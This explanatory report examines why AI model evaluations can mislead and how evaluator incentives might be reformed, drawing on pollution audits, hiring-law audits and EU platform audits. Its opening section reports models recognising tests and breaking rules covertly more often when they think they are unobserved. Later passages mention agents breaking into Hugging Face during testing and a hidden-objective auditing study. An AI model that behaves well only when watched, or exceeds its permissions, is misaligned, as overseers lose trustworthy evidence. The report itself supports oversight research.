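Some models now suspect very often that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers a series of tests on unreleased models. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how often the model behaved differently, since a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would.

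Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether suspecting a test changes the behaviour of o3, an older OpenAI model, by editing its written reasoning. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate changed less, falling from 24.5% to 18.6%. The first comparison suggests that a test o3 recognised could have missed close to half of its covert actions. Newer models may respond more or less strongly.

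Reading a model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview, in which an analysis of the model's internals found recognition that the model hadn't written down in 6.5% of cases, while the model wrote it down in only 0.8%. Apollo argues that evaluators should assume recognition is always present and affects every black-box result. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from more access, and the o3 experiment covers only one model. But outsiders couldn't have run either study without the access Apollo is asking for, so a model's owner can make this problem much easier or harder to deal with, even though the owner didn't create it.

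When a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour loses more value as evidence than its bad behaviour does. A model that behaves well in a test it has recognised might behave worse elsewhere. If it behaves badly, its suspicion that nothing was real is a poor excuse, since Mythos 5 reached that conclusion about real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

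### Reports that claim too much

A report can mislead even when the test was competent. The usual mistake is to turn "we found no problem" into "there is no problem", which leaves out how many runs the evaluators did, which tasks they chose, and the chance that the model recognised the test.

AISI avoided this in a report on whether recent Claude models would undermine AI safety research. It warned that its results were "not sufficient to conclude that models will never undermine safety work", because it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the models had recognised them.

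Anthropic's four hacking incidents show how a careful search can still give the wrong total. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents that AI agents had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the fourth incident in August while preparing material to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. Readers should have treated the July figure as a minimum. The total of four is much firmer because the second search covered over 3,000 times as many transcripts, although it also relied partly on an AI reviewer.

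A report can also give an accurate number that readers can't interpret. Anthropic reported that in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. The complaint is fair. If the model became slightly more polite, the audit's other results would hardly be affected, but if it dropped a plan to deceive the user, those results would be much too favourable. Still, Anthropic published a figure that makes its own audit look less reliable, and an evaluator who never measured whether the model recognised tests would have avoided this criticism.

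### Lack of effort, skill or means

Suppose an evaluator reports 100 clean runs when it needed 3,000. It may have stopped early even though it had money for more. It may not have known that 100 was too few. Or it may have been able to afford only 100. The published result is the same in each case, but the remedies differ: better incentives, better training or more money.

An evaluation can find little because the evaluators lack resources. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and rapid AI development are straining evaluators just as models are becoming harder to measure. Having only a short time with a model makes this worse.

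The evaluator's explanation isn't enough to show why an evaluation found little. An evaluator who lacked money has good reason to say so, but a lazy one has reason to claim the same thing as an excuse. One who lacked skill may not realise that anything went wrong.

Running a test another 2,900 times can be expensive, but checking that a task has a solution, or reading 20 transcripts to see whether the model cheated, takes a few hours. A lack of money is therefore a weak explanation for skipping those checks. By the same reasoning, AISI's July incident was mainly a failure of judgement. AISI had the staff to investigate and, as the later changes showed, the ability to build better controls, but it had kept an assumption about internet access that newer models had made unsafe.

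### What a reader can check

Leon Staufer, Mick Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Audit Cards* that evaluators publish a standard summary of the circumstances of each evaluation. A card would cover the auditor's identity, the evaluation's scope and methods, the auditor's resources and access, the integrity of the process, and any review of the work. Most of the existing reports that the researchers examined left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and kind of access.

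A reader can apply the same idea to any published evaluation, with or without a card.

| | What a useful report states | What should raise doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The version tested, the filters in place and any internals the evaluator saw | "Access to the model", with no further detail |
| Time | The number of working days, and whether they came before release | Only a publication date |
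| Elicitation | The tools and computing allowed in each run, and whether scores were still rising at the limit | A single score with no budget |
| Sample size | The number of runs per task, including refusals and unfinished runs, and the margin of error | "No concerning behaviour observed" |
| Funding | Who paid, who supplied free computing and who could edit the text | No statement about money or editing |

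The report on the Hugging Face investigation does well on most of these, which is partly why critics of the arrangement could be so specific about the gaps.

An audit card is less useful for judging how carefully the evaluator worked. "We ran 3,000 tests and reviewed the transcripts" could mean that the evaluator spent a month reading them closely or an afternoon running them through an unreliable AI reviewer. A reader can ask for the transcripts, but evaluators often can't publish them because they contain the owner's secrets or details that would help an attacker.

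## Why would an evaluator do a poor job, and what has been shown to prevent it?

An evaluator does all the work of a careful evaluation but may get little of the benefit, because readers usually can't tell it from a careless one. The evaluator's track record doesn't settle the question either, because few reported faults could mean that it studied good systems closely or that it hardly looked at bad ones. Buechel and Muehlheusser's *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* makes the general point that very different amounts of monitoring can produce the same number of detections.

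An evaluator that finds a fault can also lose money or access. An owner that pays for the evaluation can hire someone more lenient next time, and one that only grants access can withdraw it. The METR and Redwood investigators admitted that this kind of worry affected how they drafted their report on OpenAI's agents.

Some people work carefully whether or not anyone checks. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) ran a field experiment that varied how much an employer monitored its staff. A significant fraction of employees took advantage of weaker monitoring, but many did not respond to it at all. Evaluators who took the job because they worry about AI may well be conscientious too, but outsiders can't easily tell which evaluators are.

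### How good does an inspection have to be?

In the trust game, inspections were always accurate. Suppose instead that an inspection catches a bad system with probability *q*, and that the evaluator inspects every time and trusts any system that passes. The owner earns $25,000 by cooperating and an average of $150,000 × (1 − *q*) by defecting, so it cooperates only if *q* is at least 5/6. If inspections caught four out of five bad systems, the owner would still defect, because defecting would earn it $30,000 on average.

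A fine lowers the requirement. If an owner caught defecting pays *F*, *q* has to be at least 125/(150 + *F*), the same formula as for the inspection rate with a fine.

| Fine on an owner caught defecting | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| $100,000 | 50% |
| $350,000 | 25% |
| $1 million | 11% |

The numbers are illustrative, and 5/6 is not a target for real evaluations. They also assume the evaluator inspects every system. If she inspects only some, her effective detection rate is the share she inspects multiplied by *q*. For example, if she inspects 80% of bad systems and catches half of those, her effective rate is 40%, which is too low for a fine of $100,000.

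Very large fines are a problem if inspections also raise false alarms. Suppose an inspection wrongly fails 5% of honest systems. With a fine of $100,000, an honest owner still earns 18.75 on average, though the detection rate now has to be 52.5%. With a fine of $1 million, an honest owner loses about 26 on average and would do better to stay out of the market. Penalties on the owner alone therefore can't easily make up for a weak evaluator.

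### What makes careful work worthwhile?

The evaluator faces a similar calculation. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a proper evaluation costs it $100,000 more than a nominal one, and that being caught doing a nominal one would lose it $1 million in business. Proper work is then worthwhile if the chance of being caught shirking is at least 10%.

If nobody checks an evaluator's work, shirking is exposed mostly by accident. Suppose one system in 20 has a serious fault that a nominal evaluation would miss, and half of those faults later become public. A shirking evaluator then has a 2.5% chance of exposure. That costs it $25,000 on average, which still leaves it $75,000 better off than a careful evaluator. Shirking also becomes safer as owners behave better, because there are fewer faults to miss.

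A back-check is a second, independent inspection of a sample of cases, and it makes shirking more likely to be caught. If somebody repeats 20% of evaluations and recognises shirking half the time, a shirked evaluation has a 10% chance of being caught even if no accident occurs.

However, that only persuades the evaluator to look. Suppose it finds a fault and expects to lose $500,000 of future work from the owner if it reports it. It then does better to hide the fault unless the chance of exposure is at least 50%. If back-checks detect a cover-up only half the time, somebody would have to repeat every evaluation to reach 50%. It would probably be cheaper to take away the owner's power over the evaluator's future work.

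### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of these ideas comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has made highly polluting factories submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and measures their pollution. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, though the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and an audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

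In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that this system had largely broken down. Auditors and plants told them an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but taking the measurements at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

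With the regulator's help, the researchers changed the system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The new rules applied in 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
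- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

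The other plants kept the old system. Late in the second year, the engineering colleges also visited some of those plants, so the researchers could compare how honest auditors were under each system.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report that a plant was just within the limit. They reported only 7% of plants as over the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, while the back-checks found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as compliant. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, but suspiciously many particulate readings still fell just below the limit.

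Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from attracting better auditors. Higher pay alone is also a poor explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements instead of skipping them cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

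The plants under the new system responded by cutting pollution, which was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest audits changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on the results. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a violation was less than one and a half times the limit.

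The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Accuracy pay may have had an effect, since reported pollution at the plants under the new rules fell during the first year and then jumped when the bonus began. The researchers think the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee and still invent readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win them business if they weren't assigned at random. The researchers tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, and warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might begin to collude with auditors.

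#### Would the same reforms work for AI?

AI evaluations are harder to repeat than pollution readings because two competent teams can get quite different performance out of the same model. If accuracy pay depends on matching the back-checker's result, an evaluator who is better at elicitation than the back-checker could lose pay for doing better work.

Back-checks would be most reliable for questions with a clear answer, such as whether each task had a solution, whether the evaluator counted refusals separately, and whether the automatic scores matched what happened in the transcripts. Checking saved transcripts doesn't require new access to the model, though somebody would have to protect any secrets in them.

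Random assignment is also harder when few evaluators have the necessary skills. An evaluator needs time to learn how a company's systems work, and with a new evaluator every year, each one would have to start from scratch. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in settings like this. These would still prevent an owner from dismissing an evaluator over a bad report, which is probably the most important part of random assignment.

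### Choosing among honest evaluators

An owner that can choose its evaluator may get an inflated result even if nobody lies. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, 2009) shows how, using a model of the credit ratings that investors use to judge bonds and similar assets. Each rating agency in the model gives its honest estimate, which is right on average but contains some error. The seller can collect several ratings and publish the most favourable.

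The agencies' ratings of a simple asset are nearly the same, so the seller gains little by choosing among them, but their ratings of a complex asset differ more, and the highest is likely to be well above the truth. The investors in the model don't allow for this, so they overvalue the asset. Competition makes the problem worse, because the more agencies a seller can choose from, the higher the best rating is likely to be.

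The same arithmetic would apply to a safety score. Suppose a system's true score is 60 points, and evaluators' errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

| Typical error (standard deviation) | Average published score, one evaluator | Better of two | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 60 | 61.1 | 62.3 |
| 10 points | 60 | 65.6 | 71.6 |

An owner that can shop around for evaluators therefore benefits from a system that is hard to evaluate, even if the system has no particular fault to hide. The owner can also inflate the system's score without pressuring evaluators, so rules about their honesty wouldn't prevent this.

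Publishing every result would fix this. The average of all five scores would be unbiased, and its typical error would be about 4.5 points instead of 10. Readers would need to know that no other evaluations were run, so evaluators could publicly register each one before starting it. It is hard to establish how often AI owners shop for evaluators, because unfavourable evaluations can be kept private.

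### Paying auditors who find nothing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both eyes open* that paying auditors for each fault they find could ruin a market for AI auditing. In their model, AI companies must use private auditors, and the government pays those auditors a reward. An auditor can spend 1 unit on good tools and staff, or save the money and catch nothing. Companies see which kind of auditor they have before they decide whether to take safety precautions. Both companies and auditors learn by copying whoever is doing best.

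Suppose the government pays a bounty for every unsafe company an auditor catches. Companies that face a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor earns no bounty and loses the 1 unit it invested. A bad auditor also catches nobody, but it has spent nothing. Auditors learn to stop investing, and companies then go back to behaving unsafely.

Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every auditor but takes the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. Good auditors keep the payment because the companies they audit behave safely. A payment of more than 1 makes good auditing worthwhile. In the main example, the payment is 1.2 and a good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time.

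This seems to contradict the trust game, where paying the evaluator a bounty for each defection she caught made the owner defect half as often. The results differ because the owner in the trust game has to guess whether the evaluator will inspect, so it sometimes defects and there is something to catch, while the company in Bova and colleagues' model adjusts to an auditor it can see. AI owners are probably closer to that company, since they grant the access, can count the queries and answer the evaluator's questions. A bounty would work better for effort the owner can't observe, such as analysis in the evaluator's own offices.

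Vigilant incentives also require the government to find out what auditors missed, which is difficult. In the model, a bad auditor with an unsafe client always loses its payment. If the government discovered such failures only one time in five, the payment would have to be more than 5 instead of more than 1, because a bad auditor would keep it the other four times. The proposal therefore needs back-checks or something like them, and Bova and colleagues say that governments would have to keep a strong capacity to monitor the AI market.

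Payments of this size also fail if companies cut corners whatever the auditor does, because even a good auditor then misses some cases and loses its payment too often. A higher detection rate is not always better in the model, because it can slow companies down where the risk is too low to justify the delay.

The model has 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. The published version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), reports that reducing the auditors to about ten makes no difference, but reducing the companies to about ten weakens the benefit. This is a concern for evaluating the most capable models, which only a handful of companies build. No experiment has tested the proposal on real auditors, so the evidence against bounties is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

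### Planting faults

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) starts with Ann, who runs a restaurant and pays Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Only Bob knows whether he counted. If Ann pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he can report one every night. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count.

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes some money from the till on a few nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count to know which answer will earn his wage.

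The size of each payment matters. Suppose Ann takes money on 5% of nights. If every correct report earned the same wage, Bob could get paid 95% of the time by reporting that all was well without looking. Under Rahman's formula, the rarer answer earns more. If counting costs Bob 1 in effort, he receives 20 for correctly reporting a planted mismatch and about 1.05 for correctly reporting none. Guessing then earns him 1 on average, whichever answer he gives. Counting earns him 2, which leaves 1 after subtracting the effort, so slightly higher payments make counting the better choice.

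Tests like this are already common. Rahman mentions airport security, where US authorities superimpose images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and online piecework, where employers mix in pictures whose quality they know. Duflo and colleagues consider their back-checks a good substitute for planting, because pollution naturally varies enough that an auditor can't guess the right reading.

Planted faults give an evaluator something to find even when owners behave well. They could therefore also help with the problem in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where the auditor model almost stopped checking once checking earned it too little.

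If planted faults are very rare, the reward for finding one has to be very large. If faults were planted on 1% of nights, Ann would owe Bob 100 for finding one. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) finds a related problem in contracts that allow random second inspections. The buyer can always save money by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment when it does inspect, so there is no best contract without some limit, such as a cap on the payment. An evaluator might also doubt that anyone would honour a huge and unlikely reward. A planting scheme for AI would therefore need a reasonable number of faults, and each costs money to make.

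Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective comes close to a planting scheme, but it was meant to study auditing methods, and as far as the published account shows, nobody's fee or licence depended on the result. The experiment also shows that a missed fault doesn't prove the evaluator was lazy, since the team that failed had less access than the others.

Planted faults would have to resemble natural ones, or evaluators could specialise in finding the planted kind. The planted faults would also have to stay secret. Rahman warns that his scheme is vulnerable if the worker and the monitor collude, and an owner that wanted to keep a lenient evaluator in business could tell it which model to fail. Somebody other than the owner should therefore control the planting, but they would still need the owner's help, because only the owner can supply a realistic copy of the model.

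### Who pays AI evaluators, and who lets them in?

AI evaluators are already funded in several ways. Taxpayers fund AISI. METR and Redwood took no fee for the OpenAI investigation, although they used free computing. Others work for the company they evaluate, and this may become more common. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that several American proposals for licensed private verifiers would typically let developers select and pay their own, as Gujarat's factories did.

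An evaluator that refuses payment doesn't have to worry that the owner will take its fees elsewhere, but it still needs access to the model and may be able to afford fewer tests. Publicly funded evaluators also depend on access. AISI, for example, can't test an unreleased model that the company won't provide. Free computing from the owner lets an evaluator test more thoroughly, but the owner could withdraw it, as it could with fees.

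The usual reply to these worries is that reputation will keep auditors accurate. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) argued that auditing can build trust only if auditors have strong incentives to report accurately, and suggested that reputation and backing from government and civil society could help provide them. Even in Gujarat, a related study found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but 29% of readings there were still falsely reported as compliant. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to matter more in a market with only a few auditors, but note that even very concentrated US markets haven't kept reporting reliable without oversight.

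AI has only a few well-known evaluators, so a scandal would probably be damaging to any of them. But an evaluator's reputation with owners matters too, because owners decide which evaluators get access. The persistence that makes an evaluator's reports credible to readers may also make owners reluctant to invite it.

Using several evaluators reduces dependence on any one of them. Suppose three evaluators each catch half of all bad systems and their mistakes are independent. Together they catch 87.5%, which is enough to deter the owner in the trust game without any fine. But if all three use the same public tests, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the combined rate could stay close to 50%. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* also says that overlapping audits should catch more risks, but warns that audits can create false confidence.

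The benefit also depends on all the evaluators publishing their reports, since otherwise the owner can pick the most flattering one. It depends, too, on no evaluator leaving the hard work to the others. OpenAI's agreements with four embedded evaluators could provide some useful overlap if the four examine the same questions.

AI Frontiers favors compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a system has to pay the resulting claims, so careless evaluation costs it money even if nobody notices the carelessness. This gives the insurer a strong reason to evaluate well, but only for harms that lead to a claim and only up to the policy limit.

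The reforms with the best evidence behind them are mostly ones that nobody appears to have tried on AI evaluators.

| Remedy | Use with AI evaluators | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing payment | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Not tested separately in Gujarat |
| Several evaluators | Some models and companies | Helps if mistakes are independent and every result is public |
| Planted faults | Research exercises | Common in airport security |
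| Random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay | No known trial of the package | About 80% fewer false reports in Gujarat |
| Vigilant incentives | None known | A theoretical model |
| Compulsory insurance | A proposal | Not tested in the studies discussed here |

Back-checks are probably the easiest of the untried reforms to start with. An independent team could draw a random fifth of the evaluations published each year and rescore the saved transcripts, without new access to the models. Owners would have to let the team see any confidential transcripts, but they could still choose their evaluator. The check would catch careless scoring and unsolvable tasks, but it would catch an evaluator who had chosen easy tasks to please the owner only if the team also reviewed which tasks the evaluator had left out.

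## Can a law force a proper evaluation?

Gujarat had required factory audits for more than a decade before anyone made them reasonably honest, so a legal duty to evaluate isn't enough by itself. A law on AI evaluation can require four things, and some are much easier to enforce than others.

| What the law demands | How a regulator can check |
|---|---|
| An evaluation takes place | Ask for the report |
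| The owner opens its system | Ask the evaluator what it received |
| The evaluator is qualified and independent | Look at its staff, contracts and fees |
| The evaluator does good work | Repeat some of the work |

The quality of an evaluation is the hardest part to enforce because a court or regulator sees the report and not the effort behind it. An evaluator who did 100 runs when 3,000 were needed can describe them truthfully and still satisfy a duty to test the system. Legislators could require 3,000 runs, but the evaluator could then choose easy tasks, and nobody can list in advance the tasks that will matter for next year's models. If the law instead requires a "rigorous" evaluation, somebody has to decide afterwards whether it was rigorous, and the evaluator knows more about that than anyone else.

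### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144, which took effect in New York City in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses software to score or screen job applicants must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the software treats applicants of different sexes and races. The employer must also post the results on its website and tell applicants about the software.

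The main statistic is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched 391 employers' websites for these audits, spending up to half an hour per site. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

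This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

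This discretion made the duty close to optional, and employers had a financial reason to avoid it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with bad results could help the people suing.

The law also puts the duty on the buyer instead of the owner. Most employers lease their hiring tools from software companies, and an auditor working for the employer typically can't see the training data or the software company's own systems. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules leave auditors, or whoever sets their standards, to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect.

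#### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Of these, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so not all of them hid unfavorable results. But some had little to do with the tool they were supposed to test.

The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too few real applicants. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratios are close to 1 no matter how biased the tool is.

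Missing data was a much more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9, but rejects another 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women, the tool selected 45 of 150 women, and the true ratio is 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published ratios and found that 70% would be below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely, and under a milder assumption the figure was 28%.

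The city's rules allowed most of these weaknesses, so an auditor could comply and still reveal very little about whether a particular employer's tool discriminated.

#### Who checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called this enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the review, which covered the law's first two years. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

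The Comptroller in effect rechecked the regulator's work, and the check worked well. The department had missed problems that were visible in documents it already had, because it had not followed its own procedures or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

### Europe's platform audits

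The EU's Digital Services Act is much more demanding. Online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year, give the auditor all relevant data, and publish the report. The auditor must have proven technical competence, including in auditing algorithms, and its fee can't depend on the result. These rules now apply to AI companies too. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that ChatGPT has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the duties for very large search engines.

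The first 19 audits came out in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* notes that many of the platforms were already clients of these firms or had other ties to them. The consultancy FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

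KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG has a stake in how they look, but its figures are the most complete.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative opinion overall, though most had failed only a few of their many obligations. The percentages in the table add up to 100, so they apparently exclude the obligations on which an auditor gave no opinion.

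#### Where auditors gave no opinion

Those gaps were often where an opinion would have been most useful. In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG skipped six of TikTok's. The European Commission was investigating both companies, and the auditors reasoned that it might hold evidence they had not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds no legal basis for withholding conclusions on those grounds. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access wasn't the reason. Albert suspects that auditors feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

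The auditors also avoided judging the algorithms that choose what users see, even though the law gave them a right to the data and required them to have the skills. EY inspected some of YouTube's code and documents, but stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements.

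Vague legal terms were another difficulty. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, barred EY from interpreting the law and left Meta to define ambiguous words. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Meta's threshold started at seven violations in a year. Holznagel found no case where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. An auditor who accepts the owner's definitions checks whether the owner follows its own rules, which is easier than checking whether it follows the law.

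#### What happened to the critical auditor

FTI Consulting, which audited X, did give opinions on obligations under investigation, and some were negative. For instance, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected the risks on its platform. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations in this area and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation.

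In KPMG's figures for the second round, X received no negative rating on any single obligation. Its overall opinion was still negative because so many investigations were under way, whereas the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion for the same reason. X may have improved in some areas, but its change of auditor makes the two years hard to compare. This also makes part of the general improvement uncertain.

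A harsh auditor doesn't always lose the client. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI also audits Pornhub and has now rated it non-compliant on protecting minors two years running. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites. Publishing a failed audit evidently doesn't change an owner's behaviour unless the owner also expects a penalty.

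### The rules for frontier AI

Most of the newer rules for the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, require less outside evaluation than New York requires of a hiring tool.

The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest on individual models. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, as well as testing them itself. It can skip outside evaluation only if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

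The first exception relies, at least initially, on the company's own judgement of its model, which resembles the discretion that weakened Local Law 144. But the Code sets conditions for using the exception, and the Commission can question the result.

Charnock and colleagues say that "appropriate" access in the Code can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. An evaluator and an owner who disagree about access can therefore both find support in the wording.

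The Code doesn't penalise an evaluator for poor work. The AI Act allows the Commission to fine the owner up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and it can fine an owner that refuses access. It could use these evaluations to check the work of private evaluators if it had the staff to do them regularly.

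California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use outside evaluators, and to disclose how far outsiders were involved in assessing a new model. It doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, and it doesn't entitle evaluators to a particular level of access. The law allows the state to fine a developer up to $1 million per violation but sets no fine for a careless evaluator.

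SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that this duty did not apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating the agents at the time. A test can therefore harm another company without the developer having to report it under this law.

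New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. Like California's law, the act relies on disclosure and doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor.

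Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes it as the first state law to do so. A developer may release several models between audits, so a yearly audit of the company isn't a test of each model. If auditors only compare a developer's conduct with the framework it wrote for itself, they will have the same problem EY had with Meta's definitions.

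#### The trouble with a known schedule

An owner can also game regular audits if it knows what the auditor will check and when. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates an owner that reports a figure to a regulator in each of 12 periods, while an auditor checks only some of them. One simulated owner reported honestly in the periods it knew the auditor would check and exaggerated by five percentage points in the others, and the auditor never caught it. When the auditor chose the periods at random and kept the choice secret, the owner could no longer exaggerate only in the unchecked periods.

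Another simulated owner based its reports on fewer cases. If the true figure is around 40%, the margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 cases and nearly 10 points with 100, so an auditor who allows for it would notice a five-point exaggeration in the larger sample but not in the smaller one. A rule that flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases would prevent this. The simulation isn't based on how real companies behave, but both remedies are cheap, and a legislature could write them into an audit law.

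### Making careless work expensive

The law could improve evaluators' work by letting people who relied on a careless report sue. Suppose, as before, that a nominal evaluation saves the evaluator $100,000 and has a 2.5% chance of coming to light. Proper work then pays only if exposure would cost the evaluator at least $4 million. A small evaluator may not have $4 million, which would weaken the deterrent. The law could also require evaluators to carry insurance, but that would raise the price of an evaluation.

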